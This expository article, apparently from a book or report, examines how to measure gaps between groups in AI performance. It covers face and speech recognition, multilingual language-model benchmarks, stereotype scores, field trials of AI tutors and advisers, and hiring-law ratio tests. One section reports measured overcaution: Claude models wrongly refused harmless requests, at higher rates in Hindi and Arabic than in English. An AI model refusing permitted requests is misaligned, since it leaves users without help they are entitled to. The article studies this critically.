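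To measure how serious this problem is in practice, Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tested two face-recognition models on a standard set of photographs and compared several fairness measures at different cutoffs. As the cutoff rose, the gap in false matches approached zero and the gap in misses approached its maximum. He also devised a Fairness Disagreement Index, on which zero means the measures agree perfectly. The models scored between about 1.0 and 1.1, which he takes as evidence of substantial disagreement.

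The idea is sound, but the study is weak evidence for it. Alsayed's photographs had no demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names, and we can't learn anything about race or sex from the results. Some of his numbers are also inconsistent. He reports 90% accuracy for a group with a false match rate of 5% and a miss rate of 3%, but those two rates imply accuracy of at least 95%.

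A more basic problem is that the index's published formula does not account for high accuracy being good and high error rates being bad. In Alsayed's table of results by group, accuracy, false matches and misses all rank the four groups in the same order from best to worst, so an index of disagreement should be close to zero. The formula gives about 0.9 because it treats these matching orders as opposites. Most of the disagreement he reports could come from this error.

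### Causes and effects outside the test

Most of these comparisons cannot identify the cause of a gap. Ginjala and colleagues argue that the way a model compresses sound matters more for fairness than the size of its language model. Among three models of similar size, the one that compressed sound least had the smallest ratio between accents, and the one that compressed it most had the largest. But for ethnicity, the model that compressed sound least had a larger ratio than the one that compressed it most. The three models also came from different developers who used different training data, and Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of design and training data. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a single network, which gives much better evidence about cause because the rest of the network stayed the same.

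Some of the newer speech models may also have been trained on the sentences they had to transcribe, an advantage that would not help ordinary users. Common Voice takes its sentences from Wikipedia, a standard source of training text for language models. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that such training explains the results, partly because the gap between Black and white speakers persisted. The persistent gap is not decisive evidence, since a model trained on a sentence may still need clear audio of some words to recognize the sentence.

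All the speakers were reading aloud in English, and nobody in the study had to use the transcripts. Word error rate counts a missing "the" the same as a missing "not". An error rate of 8.5% may be a small nuisance to someone who dictates messages and can correct them, but a deaf student following a lecture by its captions may not know which words are wrong. If lecturers stop providing human captioners because the new software works so well for most voices, students whose lecturers have the voices it transcribes least accurately could end up with worse captions than before, even though the software has improved for every group.

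## Language models across languages and social groups

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, much of it in English. They work better in some languages than in others, just as speech recognition models transcribe some accents better than others. Larger and newer models are usually more accurate in most languages, but they do not always reduce the gap between languages.

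### Asking the same question in two languages

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, university and professional exams. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to translate every question into English, then tested 24 models on both versions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%.

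To separate the effects of language and local knowledge, they labelled questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics questions. If a model answers one of these correctly only in English, the language is probably the problem. The table shows accuracy on these questions for the smallest and largest models they list in each of five families. Size is measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and "B" means billion.

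| Models | English version | Original language | Difference | Ratio of errors (original ÷ English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 58.8% → 69.2% | 49.6% → 65.2% | 9.2 → 4.0 points | 1.22 → 1.13 |
| Qwen 3, 8B to 32B | 69.7% → 71.6% | 60.1% → 64.3% | 9.6 → 7.3 points | 1.32 → 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 53.8% → 66.8% | 37.5% → 56.7% | 16.3 → 10.1 points | 1.35 → 1.30 |
| Aya Expanse, 8B to 32B | 56.3% → 63.0% | 39.8% → 50.0% | 16.5 → 13.0 points | 1.38 → 1.35 |
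| Apertus, 8B to 70B | 48.9% → 50.6% | 39.7% → 41.4% | 9.2 → 9.2 points | 1.18 → 1.19 |

In four of the five families, the larger model was more accurate in both versions and narrowed the gap by both measures. Yet Romanou and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable evidence that the gap narrows as models grow. They base this on a regression, a statistical model fitted to many individual answers:

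log-odds of a correct answer = 0.168 + 0.430*s* − 0.371*L* + 0.079*sL*.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The variable *s* is the logarithm of the model's size, measured from the average, and *L* is 1 for a question in its original language and 0 for its English version. The full equation also adjusts for the model's family, the language and the question. A positive coefficient on the last term means that the gap is smaller for larger models, but the plausible range for this coefficient runs from −0.214 to 0.447, which includes zero.

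That range is very wide. For a typical question and a model of average size, the equation gives an accuracy of 54% in English and 45% in the original language. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times as large would have an accuracy of 76% in English. With the other coefficients held fixed, its accuracy in the original language would be 72% at the best estimate, 57% at one end of the range and 86% at the other. So the gap could double, almost disappear or reverse, and the regression shows neither that it narrows nor that it stays the same.

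Even a coefficient of exactly zero would mean only that the gap in log-odds stayed the same. The larger model would then score 76% and 69%, so the difference would shrink from 9 points to 7, while the ratio of errors would rise from 1.2 to 1.3.

The regression may look less encouraging than the table partly because it includes some very small models that the table omits. As in image recognition, a gap can open as models go from useless to useful. If it closes again as they become good, a straight line fitted to all the models would not show either change.

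### Newer models, local facts and faulty questions

Among newer models, Google's Gemma 4 improved on the largest Gemma 3 in both versions and cut the difference from 4.0 points to 1.2. Qwen 3.5 also had a smaller difference than the largest Qwen 3, 4.8 points instead of 7.3. But its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.8% in English and from 64.3% to 64.0% in the original languages, so the gap narrowed because English got worse. (The Qwen 3.5 model was also somewhat smaller.)

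Three of the four commercial models did better in the original language than in English. This does not mean that they serve Yoruba speakers better than English speakers, because nobody fully checked GPT-5.5's translations, and a bad translation can make an easy question impossible to answer.

People can sometimes get around a language gap by asking in English, but that doesn't help if the model lacks the fact. Romanou and colleagues found that the models they tested, taken together, did no better than chance on 13.6% of questions about particular places, whether asked in the original language or in English. The share was 34% for questions from Ghana and 30% for those from Nigeria.

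Some of these failures may be due to flawed questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model, averaged 79.7% across all languages but only 23% in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia. It also scored just 32% in Galician, which is so close to Portuguese that weak language skills probably don't explain the result. An error in the answer key would lower every model's score and make a gap look permanent.

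### When one language stands still

A gap can also widen when larger models greatly help speakers of one language but barely help speakers of another. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested 14 openly available models on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. The task was to pick which of four proverbs best fits a modern situation, such as a teacher checking exam papers twice.

| Models | Arabic | Amharic | Difference | Ratio of errors (Amharic ÷ Arabic) |
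|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7B to 32B | 44.7% → 67.4% | 29.6% → 30.7% | 15.1 → 36.7 points | 1.3 → 2.1 |
| Aya 23, 8B to 35B | 44.4% → 54.5% | 25.1% → 25.0% | 19.3 → 29.5 points | 1.3 → 1.6 |
| Aya Expanse, 8B to 32B | 53.5% → 63.3% | 25.4% → 32.7% | 28.1 → 30.6 points | 1.6 → 1.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | 50.6% → 70.1% | 30.3% → 41.3% | 20.3 → 28.8 points | 1.4 → 2.0 |

The larger Qwen model gained 23 points in Arabic and 51 in Japanese, where it reached 89%. In Amharic it gained one point, well within the margin of error for a test of 716 questions. No group's score fell, so this was a Pareto improvement, but Amharic speakers barely benefited.

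Haj Ahmed and Grissom describe the effect of model size in Amharic as negligible. That is true of Qwen and the older Aya models, but Gemma's gain of 11 points is too large to call negligible. With Gemma, speakers of both languages gained, but the gap between them still widened.

Each language had its own proverbs, so part of the gap at any one size may reflect harder questions. The Amharic questions may also be worse. A language model wrote the situations, and three other models judged the questions, flagging 35% of the Amharic ones as doubtful, compared with 4% of the Arabic ones. Removing the flagged questions barely changed the scores of the five best models. But the judges often failed to produce a valid rating in Amharic, so they may have missed many bad questions.

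Haj Ahmed and Grissom suggest that size helps only once a model has a minimum command of a language. If so, the gap could shrink again when models pass that threshold in Amharic. Commercial models do much better on another test, though it uses translated academic questions instead of proverbs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers 86.7% of these questions correctly in Amharic.

### High scores and remaining errors

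That figure comes from the system card, a developer's report on a new model, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card compares five commercial models on the same academic questions in 42 languages. The table shows errors instead of correct answers, and "low-resource" refers to 12 languages with relatively little training text, such as Igbo, Yoruba and Nepali.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
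|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in English | 6.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 5.6% |
| Average errors, low-resource languages | 18.7% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Difference | 11.8 points | 9.1 points | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Ratio of errors | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Errors in the worst language | 26.8% (Yoruba) | 23.3% (Igbo) | 19.2% (Igbo) | 17.6% (Yoruba) | 13.8% (Yoruba) |

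From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the gap narrowed by both measures, almost entirely because errors fell in low-resource languages. The highest error rate for any language also fell, although the rate for Igbo rose from 22.1% to 23.3%. Anthropic gave the newer model more freedom to reason before answering, so some of the gain may come from the settings rather than the model.

High scores leave less room for a large difference between languages, but they don't determine its size. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro had the same error rate in English, yet Sonnet 4.5 made almost 50% more errors than GPT-5.2 Pro in low-resource languages. Opus 4.6 made fewer errors than Sonnet 4.6 in both English and low-resource languages. The difference between its two error rates was smaller than Sonnet 4.6's, but the ratio between them was slightly larger.

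In a second test, of English and ten Indian languages, error rates fell by about 16% in both groups from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. They fell from 9.9% to 8.3% in English and from an average of 12.7% to 10.6% in the Indian languages. The ratio of the Indian-language error rate to the English rate therefore stayed at 1.28, while the difference shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 2.3. Accuracy rose in all eleven languages.

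Readers can make these comparisons only when a developer publishes the accuracy for each language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide to earlier Claude models, gives accuracy only as a percentage of accuracy in English. For Yoruba, the figure rose from 64.9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 76.7% for Sonnet 3.7, then fell to 76.4% for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4's accuracy in Yoruba may still have risen, if accuracy in English rose slightly faster. Relative accuracy also doesn't show how many more errors a model makes in another language than in English. A score of 95% relative to English means about 1.5 times as many errors if English accuracy is 90%, and about 3.5 times as many if it is 98%.

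Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives even less detail, reporting an average accuracy of 94.0% over the 42 languages, up from 93.6% for Fable 5. If the error rate in one of those languages rose from 5% to 50%, the average would fall by only about one percentage point.

### Lower stereotype scores outside English

More correct answers are clearly better than fewer, but measures of harm can be harder to interpret because a score may fall without the harm becoming less common.

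Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how strongly ten openly available models favoured stereotypes in eight languages. A typical test gives the model a sentence about a nurse finishing a night shift, followed by "She was exhausted" or "He was exhausted" in otherwise identical continuations. The stereotype score compares how likely the model finds each one:

score = *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*),

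where *S* is the model's average probability for each piece of text in the stereotyped version, and *C* is the same for the other version. (The average is a geometric mean.) A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means that the model favours the stereotype.

The average score was 0.536 in English and lower in all seven other languages, for all ten models. Hindi and Swahili had the lowest averages, at about 0.505. The models favoured the stereotyped version of 63% of the sentences in English and 51% in Swahili.

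A lower bias score in Swahili does not necessarily mean that the models are less biased in that language. Kumar reworded the English sentences to measure how much scores change when the language stays the same. The drop in scores was clearly larger than rewording could explain in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, and borderline in Arabic, Chinese and French. In Spanish, there was no detectable drop beyond the effect of rewording.

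But even a real drop in the average does not necessarily mean less stereotyping. Suppose a model scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 on four English sentences, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3 on their translations. Its preference reverses on the second sentence, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.5, but every score is still 0.2 away from the neutral value of 0.5.

Kumar's results are similar. In most of the languages, scores were about as far from 0.5 as in English. (Hindi scores were closer, which Kumar attributes to longer sentences diluting the effect of a single word.) An English sentence's score correlated at 0.48 with the score of its reworded version, but at only 0.23 with the score of its translation. Rewording a sentence in Hindi or Spanish hardly changed its score, with correlations above 0.8, so random noise in those languages cannot explain the mismatch. The models had consistent preferences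 in Hindi and Spanish that differed from their preferences in English.

Bad translation explains little of the drop, although some errors were glaring, such as translating the name Ebony as a type of wood. When Kumar kept only the 69% of translations that another language model judged fully faithful, the drop beyond what rewording caused was 0.018, compared with 0.020 for all translations. The models may have different associations in different languages, or a faithful translation may still express something different to its readers. Kumar could not separate these explanations because every model received the same translations.

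Most of the test sentences also came from English collections. A model could score 0.5 on all of them in Hindi and still repeat stereotypes about caste that the English collections omit. A low score in Hindi would not mean that Hindi speakers receive better treatment, because a stereotype harms the people it describes, who may not be Hindi speakers.

The same caution applies to comparisons between successive models. If the stereotype score fell from 0.54 to 0.51 in a new version, its developer would still have to show that preferences had weakened and not just changed direction before asking which groups had gained most.

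### Wrongful refusals

Chatbots also sometimes refuse harmless requests because the topic is sensitive. A drop in these refusals is more clearly an improvement than a change in a stereotype score, because a person with a harmless request is better off with an answer. Anthropic tested successive Claude models on such requests in seven languages. The table shows the refusal rates for three of those languages.

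| | Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Opus 4.5 to 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.04% → 0.21% | 0.20% → 0.35% |
| Arabic | 0.06% → 0.45% | 1.31% → 1.08% |
| Hindi | 0.13% → 0.94% | 1.47% → 1.03% |
| Difference, Hindi minus English | 0.09 → 0.73 points | 1.27 → 0.68 points |
| Ratio of refusals, Hindi ÷ English | 3.3 → 4.5 | 7.4 → 2.9 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, wrongful refusals rose in English and fell in all six other languages. The gap between Hindi and English fell by 0.59 points, of which 0.44 came from fewer refusals in Hindi and 0.15 from more in English.

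Sonnet 4.6 refused harmless requests more often than Sonnet 4.5 in every language, and the gap between Hindi and English grew. The ratios are imprecise because the rates are so low, but the rise in Hindi from about 1 in 770 requests to about 1 in 106 is substantial. The rate of harmful responses to harmful requests fell from 2.1% to 0.2% in Hindi and from 1.4% to 0.6% in English. Reducing harmful responses may have increased refusals of harmless requests, just as moving the cutoff in a face recognition program reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

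Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 on a harder test, in which Anthropic wrapped harmless requests in elaborate justifications. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of these requests, and Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.18%. This improvement is far larger than the rise in refusals of simpler requests. But Anthropic ran this test only in English, so we can't tell from it whether Hindi speakers gained as much, or at all.

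By September 2026, the simpler test had almost stopped being informative. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, without a product's added instructions, refused none of the harmless requests in any of the seven languages, so the difference between any two languages was zero and the ratio was undefined. The same model gave harmful responses to 5.3% of harmful requests, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. With the instructions Anthropic adds in its own chatbot, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests, but the card doesn't break that figure down by language.

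## Field trials of who gains from AI tools

Two people can get very different results from an AI tool that works equally well for both. For example, one student might ask an AI tutor to explain a mistake, while another asks it for jokes. Researchers can measure such differences with a randomized trial, giving the tool to people chosen at random and comparing each kind of user with similar people who did not get it.

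### Mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

Google ran a trial of this kind in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone in late 2025. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) gives the details. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, using a mode that mostly responds with guiding questions instead of answers. The other classes had ordinary lessons.

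Of the 1,763 students, 1,423 took a test both before and after. Students in the Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead (plausible range 0.03 to 0.49), about enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of such trials, notes that they took the final test without AI. The gain therefore reflects what they had learned.

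Stronger students gained more. Google does not report a separate result for weaker students, but it fits a straight line to the data:

effect of Gemini = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score,

where the starting score is in standard deviations from the average. The table shows what Google's model implies for students in the same school and grade, with the final score of an average student in ordinary lessons set to zero.

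| Starting score | Final score, ordinary lessons | Final score, with Gemini | Effect of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below average | −0.19 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Average | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 above average | +0.19 | +0.63 | +0.45 |
| Difference, highest minus lowest | 0.37 | 0.76 | +0.39 |

The difference between the stronger and weaker student is about twice as large with Gemini as without it. (These scores have no true zero, so dividing one student's score by another's would be meaningless.)

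On these estimates, both students gain and the gap widens, but the weaker student's gain is too small to be sure of, because it is uncertain by roughly 0.25 in either direction if the errors in the two coefficients are independent. The line also predicts a loss for anyone who started more than 1.28 below average, perhaps 7% of students. This is weak evidence of a loss, because most of the students used to fit the line started much closer to the average.

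The results by grade are a clearer warning, because grade 8 students gained about 0.35 from Gemini while grade 7 students lost 0.08. The loss is statistically significant, but only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so a few unusual classes could account for it.

In ordinary lessons, girls finished 0.32 behind boys with the same starting score. With Gemini, they finished 0.23 behind, though this narrowing could be due to chance. The Gemini lessons widened the gap between strong and weak students but, as far as anyone can tell, not the gap between girls and boys.

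### Small businesses in Kenya

An AI adviser in Kenya seems to have left some users worse off than they would have been without it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a trial with 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and clothes shops. In 2023 they gave 322 owners a WhatsApp adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received links to business guides, which hardly anyone mentioned using.

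The researchers had already surveyed each owner's revenue and profit three times, and they used those results to split the sample at the median. They detected no average effect of the adviser. But owners in the lower half did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it, while those in the upper half may have done over 15% better. If both figures are right, the adviser raised the ratio of the upper half's results to the lower half's by about 28% (1.15 ÷ 0.90 = 1.28).

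This is a case where some people lose and the gap widens. The loss is better established than the gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they had made, the *p*-value was 0.02 for the lower half and 0.09 for the upper half. (A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no real effect.)

### Customer support agents

Customer support shows the opposite pattern. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for an American software company. The company gave some of them a program that suggested replies, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. On average, the program raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3.

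The least skilled fifth of agents resolved about 0.5 more problems per hour, a gain of 36%. The most skilled fifth handled slightly more chats per hour but did not resolve detectably more problems. Judged by output, this was a Pareto improvement that narrowed the gap between the two groups by about half a problem per hour.

The most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller proportion of their chats, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. This drop in quality was not leveling down, because the least skilled agents improved.

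Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that bonuses typically made up 20 to 40% of an agent's earnings. A narrower gap in output therefore probably meant a narrower gap in pay, at least until the company changed its targets or hiring.

Only a pilot with about 50 agents was randomized. Managers decided when each of the other agents would start using the program, mainly based on how to keep enough staff on duty during training. The results depend on the assumption that, without the program, agents who started early would have followed the same trend as the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite several controlled experiments, on professional writing, law exams and consulting, in which AI likewise helped weaker performers most.

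### Remedial mathematics in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested an AI tutor on students who were already behind. They randomly assigned grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, an online practice program, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Other grades kept their usual remedial sessions, often with other practice software. The combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year over two school years.

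The gain did not clearly vary with students' starting scores, sex, race, family income or special-education status. But the average gain was only 0.04 per term, and for most of these comparisons the trial could rule out only differences larger than about 0.05. One group could have gained 0.06 and another 0.02, a third as much, without the trial detecting the difference. The trial therefore does not show whether the gaps among these students widened or narrowed.

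The programme may still have narrowed the gap between these students and the rest of the school, since only students below grade level received it. Giving a tool only to students who are behind can narrow the gap even if the tool would help every student equally.

### Groups defined by a starting score

Sorting people by past performance can produce misleading results because of *regression to the mean*. A test score partly reflects luck, so students who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next without any help, and those who do unusually well tend to do worse.

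The Sierra Leone results show how large the effect can be. In ordinary lessons, students who started 1 standard deviation below average finished only 0.19 below. In the Gemini classes, weak students rose from −1 to −0.13 and strong ones fell from +1 to +0.63. Gemini widened the gap relative to ordinary lessons, but anyone who looked only at the Gemini classes might conclude that it had narrowed the gap.

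Randomization solves most of this problem because luck affects both sets of classes equally. But a few of the students with low starting scores were average students having a bad day, and counting them as weak students makes the two score groups look more alike. The true difference in gains may therefore be larger than Google's estimate.

In Kenya, averaging three surveys reduced the role of luck. Regression to the mean is a greater risk in the customer support study, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their performance over three months and had no randomly chosen comparison group of equally weak agents. They point out that output rose at every skill level after the program arrived, whereas regression to the mean should have lowered the best agents' output. That is evidence against a large distortion, although a general upward trend could hide a small one.

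The results by length of service are more convincing, because an agent's time in the job does not depend on luck. Even after the researchers adjusted for skill, agents with less than a month's experience solved about 0.7 more problems per hour with AI, while those with more than a year's experience did not improve.

In the Tennessee trial, students left remedial sessions once their scores improved, so following only those who stayed would have missed many of the students who improved. Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the analysis. When they looked only at students still in remediation, those in the Khanmigo grades had significantly lower starting scores than the others, a difference that was not significant in the full sample.

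The test can also hide gains. If a test has 20 questions, a student who answered 19 correctly the first time can improve by only one, so a tool that helps everyone equally will seem to help weaker students more. A test that is too hard has the opposite effect, because weak students can learn a lot and still score close to zero.

A floor effect, but not a ceiling effect, might explain why stronger students gained more in Sierra Leone, since tests that are too hard can miss weaker students' progress. The company that wrote the tests included material from earlier grades, which makes a floor effect less likely. It also scored the tests with *item response theory*, which accounts for each question's difficulty. This makes scores from different tests comparable, but it cannot detect learning that none of the questions cover.

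### Skill, advice and use

The results from Kenya and from customer support look contradictory, but both could follow from the same simple relationship:

benefit = value of the advice a person follows − value of what the person would have done alone.

Skilled people may choose better advice from an AI tool, but they also need it less. The customer support program was trained partly on chats by the company's best agents. Novices could gain a lot just by copying its suggestions, which were often better than a novice's own reply but no better than an expert's.

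Advice about running a business varies more in quality. Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion 80% of the time gains 6% on average, while one who does so 40% of the time loses 2%.

Otis and colleagues favour this explanation partly because they found little evidence for others. Both halves of their sample asked similar questions and received similar answers, and the median owner in each half received 15 pieces of advice. But the two halves followed different advice. In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues describe stronger owners making specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car-wash detergent, while weaker owners turned to discounts and advertising.

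*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to weaker owners' lack of judgement, but the evidence for this is not conclusive. Among owners in the lower half, the adviser raised the proportion who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%. But 55% of owners in the upper half mentioned them without the adviser, so these strategies can hardly be bad for everyone. Weaker owners may have used them at the wrong time, or may have had less money to absorb a price cut. Training owners to judge advice would help with the first problem but not much with the second.

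Skilled people can also follow advice too readily. The best customer support agents followed more of the program's suggestions over time, even though these slightly lowered the quality of their work.

Gains also depend on how much people use a tool. In Tennessee, 96% of students tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Students gained about as much as they would from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so Khanmigo may have contributed little. LA School Report describes a separate Stanford study in which students averaged two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, instead of the expected hour.

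Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that most students don't. If he is right, improving the tutor's answers would mainly help keen students and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. Having the tutor offer help when a student gets stuck might do more for the other students.

However, equal time with a tool does not guarantee equal benefit. In Sierra Leone, teachers built Gemini into their lessons and 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours, yet stronger students still gained more. Google suspects that motivation, computer skills and reading ability held weaker students back. There is little evidence for reading ability in its data, because the effect of Gemini barely varied with students' scores on a reading test. Pairs of students shared a device, so Google could not match conversations to individual test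 scores or tell whether the stronger partner did most of the thinking.

Some gains may also disappear when people lose access to the tool. Agents who had used the customer support software still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it. But Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. A version that gave guidance instead of answers avoided this harm.

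We can learn little about unequal access from trials like these, because the researchers or the employer supplied the tool. Outside such trials, people have to find it, pay for it or own a suitable device, and Oreopoulos and Low cite evidence that advantaged families are more likely to take up optional educational resources. Suppose a tutor raises weak students' scores by 10 points and strong students' by 5, but only 20% of weak students use it, compared with 80% of strong ones. Average scores then rise by 2 points for weak students and 4 for strong ones, so the gap between the two groups widens even though it narrows among the students who use the tutor.

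## Legal ratio tests and audits of updated models

A regulator who wants to limit the gap between groups has to choose how to measure it. For hiring, US federal agencies and New York City both chose a ratio of successes, while the European Union left the choice open. An auditor who wants to know whether a gap has changed since an earlier version of a program also has to tell a real change from chance, which most audits in one set of simulations could not do.

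### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on discrimination at work, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines' *four-fifths rule*, an agency divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group and generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of *adverse impact*.

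Suppose an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women. The ratio is 0.7, so the employer fails the ratio test. A second employer hires 90% of the men and 81% of the women, and passes with a ratio of 0.9. The difference is 9 percentage points in both cases, but the employer that passes rejects women at almost twice the rate it rejects men.

The ratio is unreliable in small samples. If an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would remove the gap. A large employer that hires 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, even though the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The guidelines therefore let agencies disregard a low ratio based on only a few people, and act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

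Failing the rule does not by itself make an employer liable. A practice has a *disparate impact* if it is neutral on its face but burdens one group more than others. The Supreme Court first allowed such claims in 1971, in a case against a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test, neither of which had much to do with the jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a modern claim.

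1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The last step depends on whether the employer had a better option, and a prioritarian would ask the same question about a widening gap. A better option may be easier to find for software than for a written exam, because a developer can try many versions of a hiring model on the same applicants.

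Researchers also use the 0.8 benchmark outside employment law. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, a 2026 review, describes a health-care model that was 88% accurate after an adjustment for fairness but scored only 0.52 on this ratio. The benchmark is harder to justify in medicine, because if one group has a disease twice as often as another, a perfect diagnostic program would have a ratio of 0.5.

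### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group.

This is the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sues may be able to use that ratio as evidence.

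Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the fraction of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. About half of all applicants always score above the median, so the scoring rate does not measure how high scores are overall. If a new version of a tool raised every applicant's score by 10 points, the median would rise by the same amount and no ratio would change.

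The median may also be far from the score an applicant needs to get an interview. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart. About 60% of the higher-scoring group and 40% of the lower-scoring group are above the median, so the published ratio is 0.67. If the employer sets a cutoff that only 5% of the higher-scoring group reaches, it will interview 1.6% of the lower-scoring group, and the ratio of interview rates will be 0.32.

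### Passing the test with a lower cutoff

An employer can often raise its ratio by selecting more people. The employer in the last example, for instance, could first interview everyone above the median and then lower the cutoff.

| | Cutoff at the median | Lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected for interview | 60% | 90% |
| Group B selected for interview | 40% | 78% |
| Difference (A minus B) | 20 points | 12 points |
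| Ratio of selection rates (B ÷ A) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Ratio of rejection rates (B ÷ A) | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The employer now passes the four-fifths rule, but an agency that compared rejection rates would conclude that the employer had become less fair to group B, for the reasons James Scanlan gives in his example of a test with a lower pass mark.

Group B benefits because 38 more of every 100 of its applicants get an interview. But if the number of jobs has not changed, each interview is less likely to lead to a job than before. The employer may pass the ratio test at the interview stage and fail it at the hiring stage.

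The same arithmetic makes the rule hardest for selective employers to satisfy. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves half a standard deviation apart, an employer that hires strictly by score has to hire about 81% of group A before its ratio reaches 0.8. All four of Scanlan's hypothetical employers would fail the rule, with ratios from 0.45 for the most selective to 0.79 for the least.

### Scanlan's complaint about regulators

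Relaxing a hiring standard tends to improve the ratio of selection rates that regulators use. Mortgage regulators compare rejection rates instead, and Scanlan complains that lenders who follow their advice to relax standards therefore look worse. He makes the same complaint about federal agencies that urge schools to suspend fewer pupils and then judge them by the ratio of suspension rates.

Scanlan cites a 2014 federal report on pupils suspended more than once in a year.

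| | White pupils | Black pupils | Difference | Ratio of harms (Black ÷ white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool | 0.15% | 0.67% | 0.5 points | 4.4 |
| Kindergarten to grade 12 | 2.23% | 6.72% | 4.5 points | 3.0 |

The high ratio between racial groups' suspension rates in preschools caused alarm. Scanlan expects schools to respond by suspending even fewer young children, and he expects the ratio to then rise further. He also reports that suspensions fell in California, Maryland, Los Angeles and Denver while the ratio grew.

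He is right that regulators should not be surprised by such a rise, or treat it as proof that a school has become more biased. But they still had good reason to want fewer suspensions. A Black child's risk of repeated suspension was about 1 in 150 in preschool and 1 in 15 in later grades. The ratio was lower in later grades, but few parents would prefer the higher risk for that reason.

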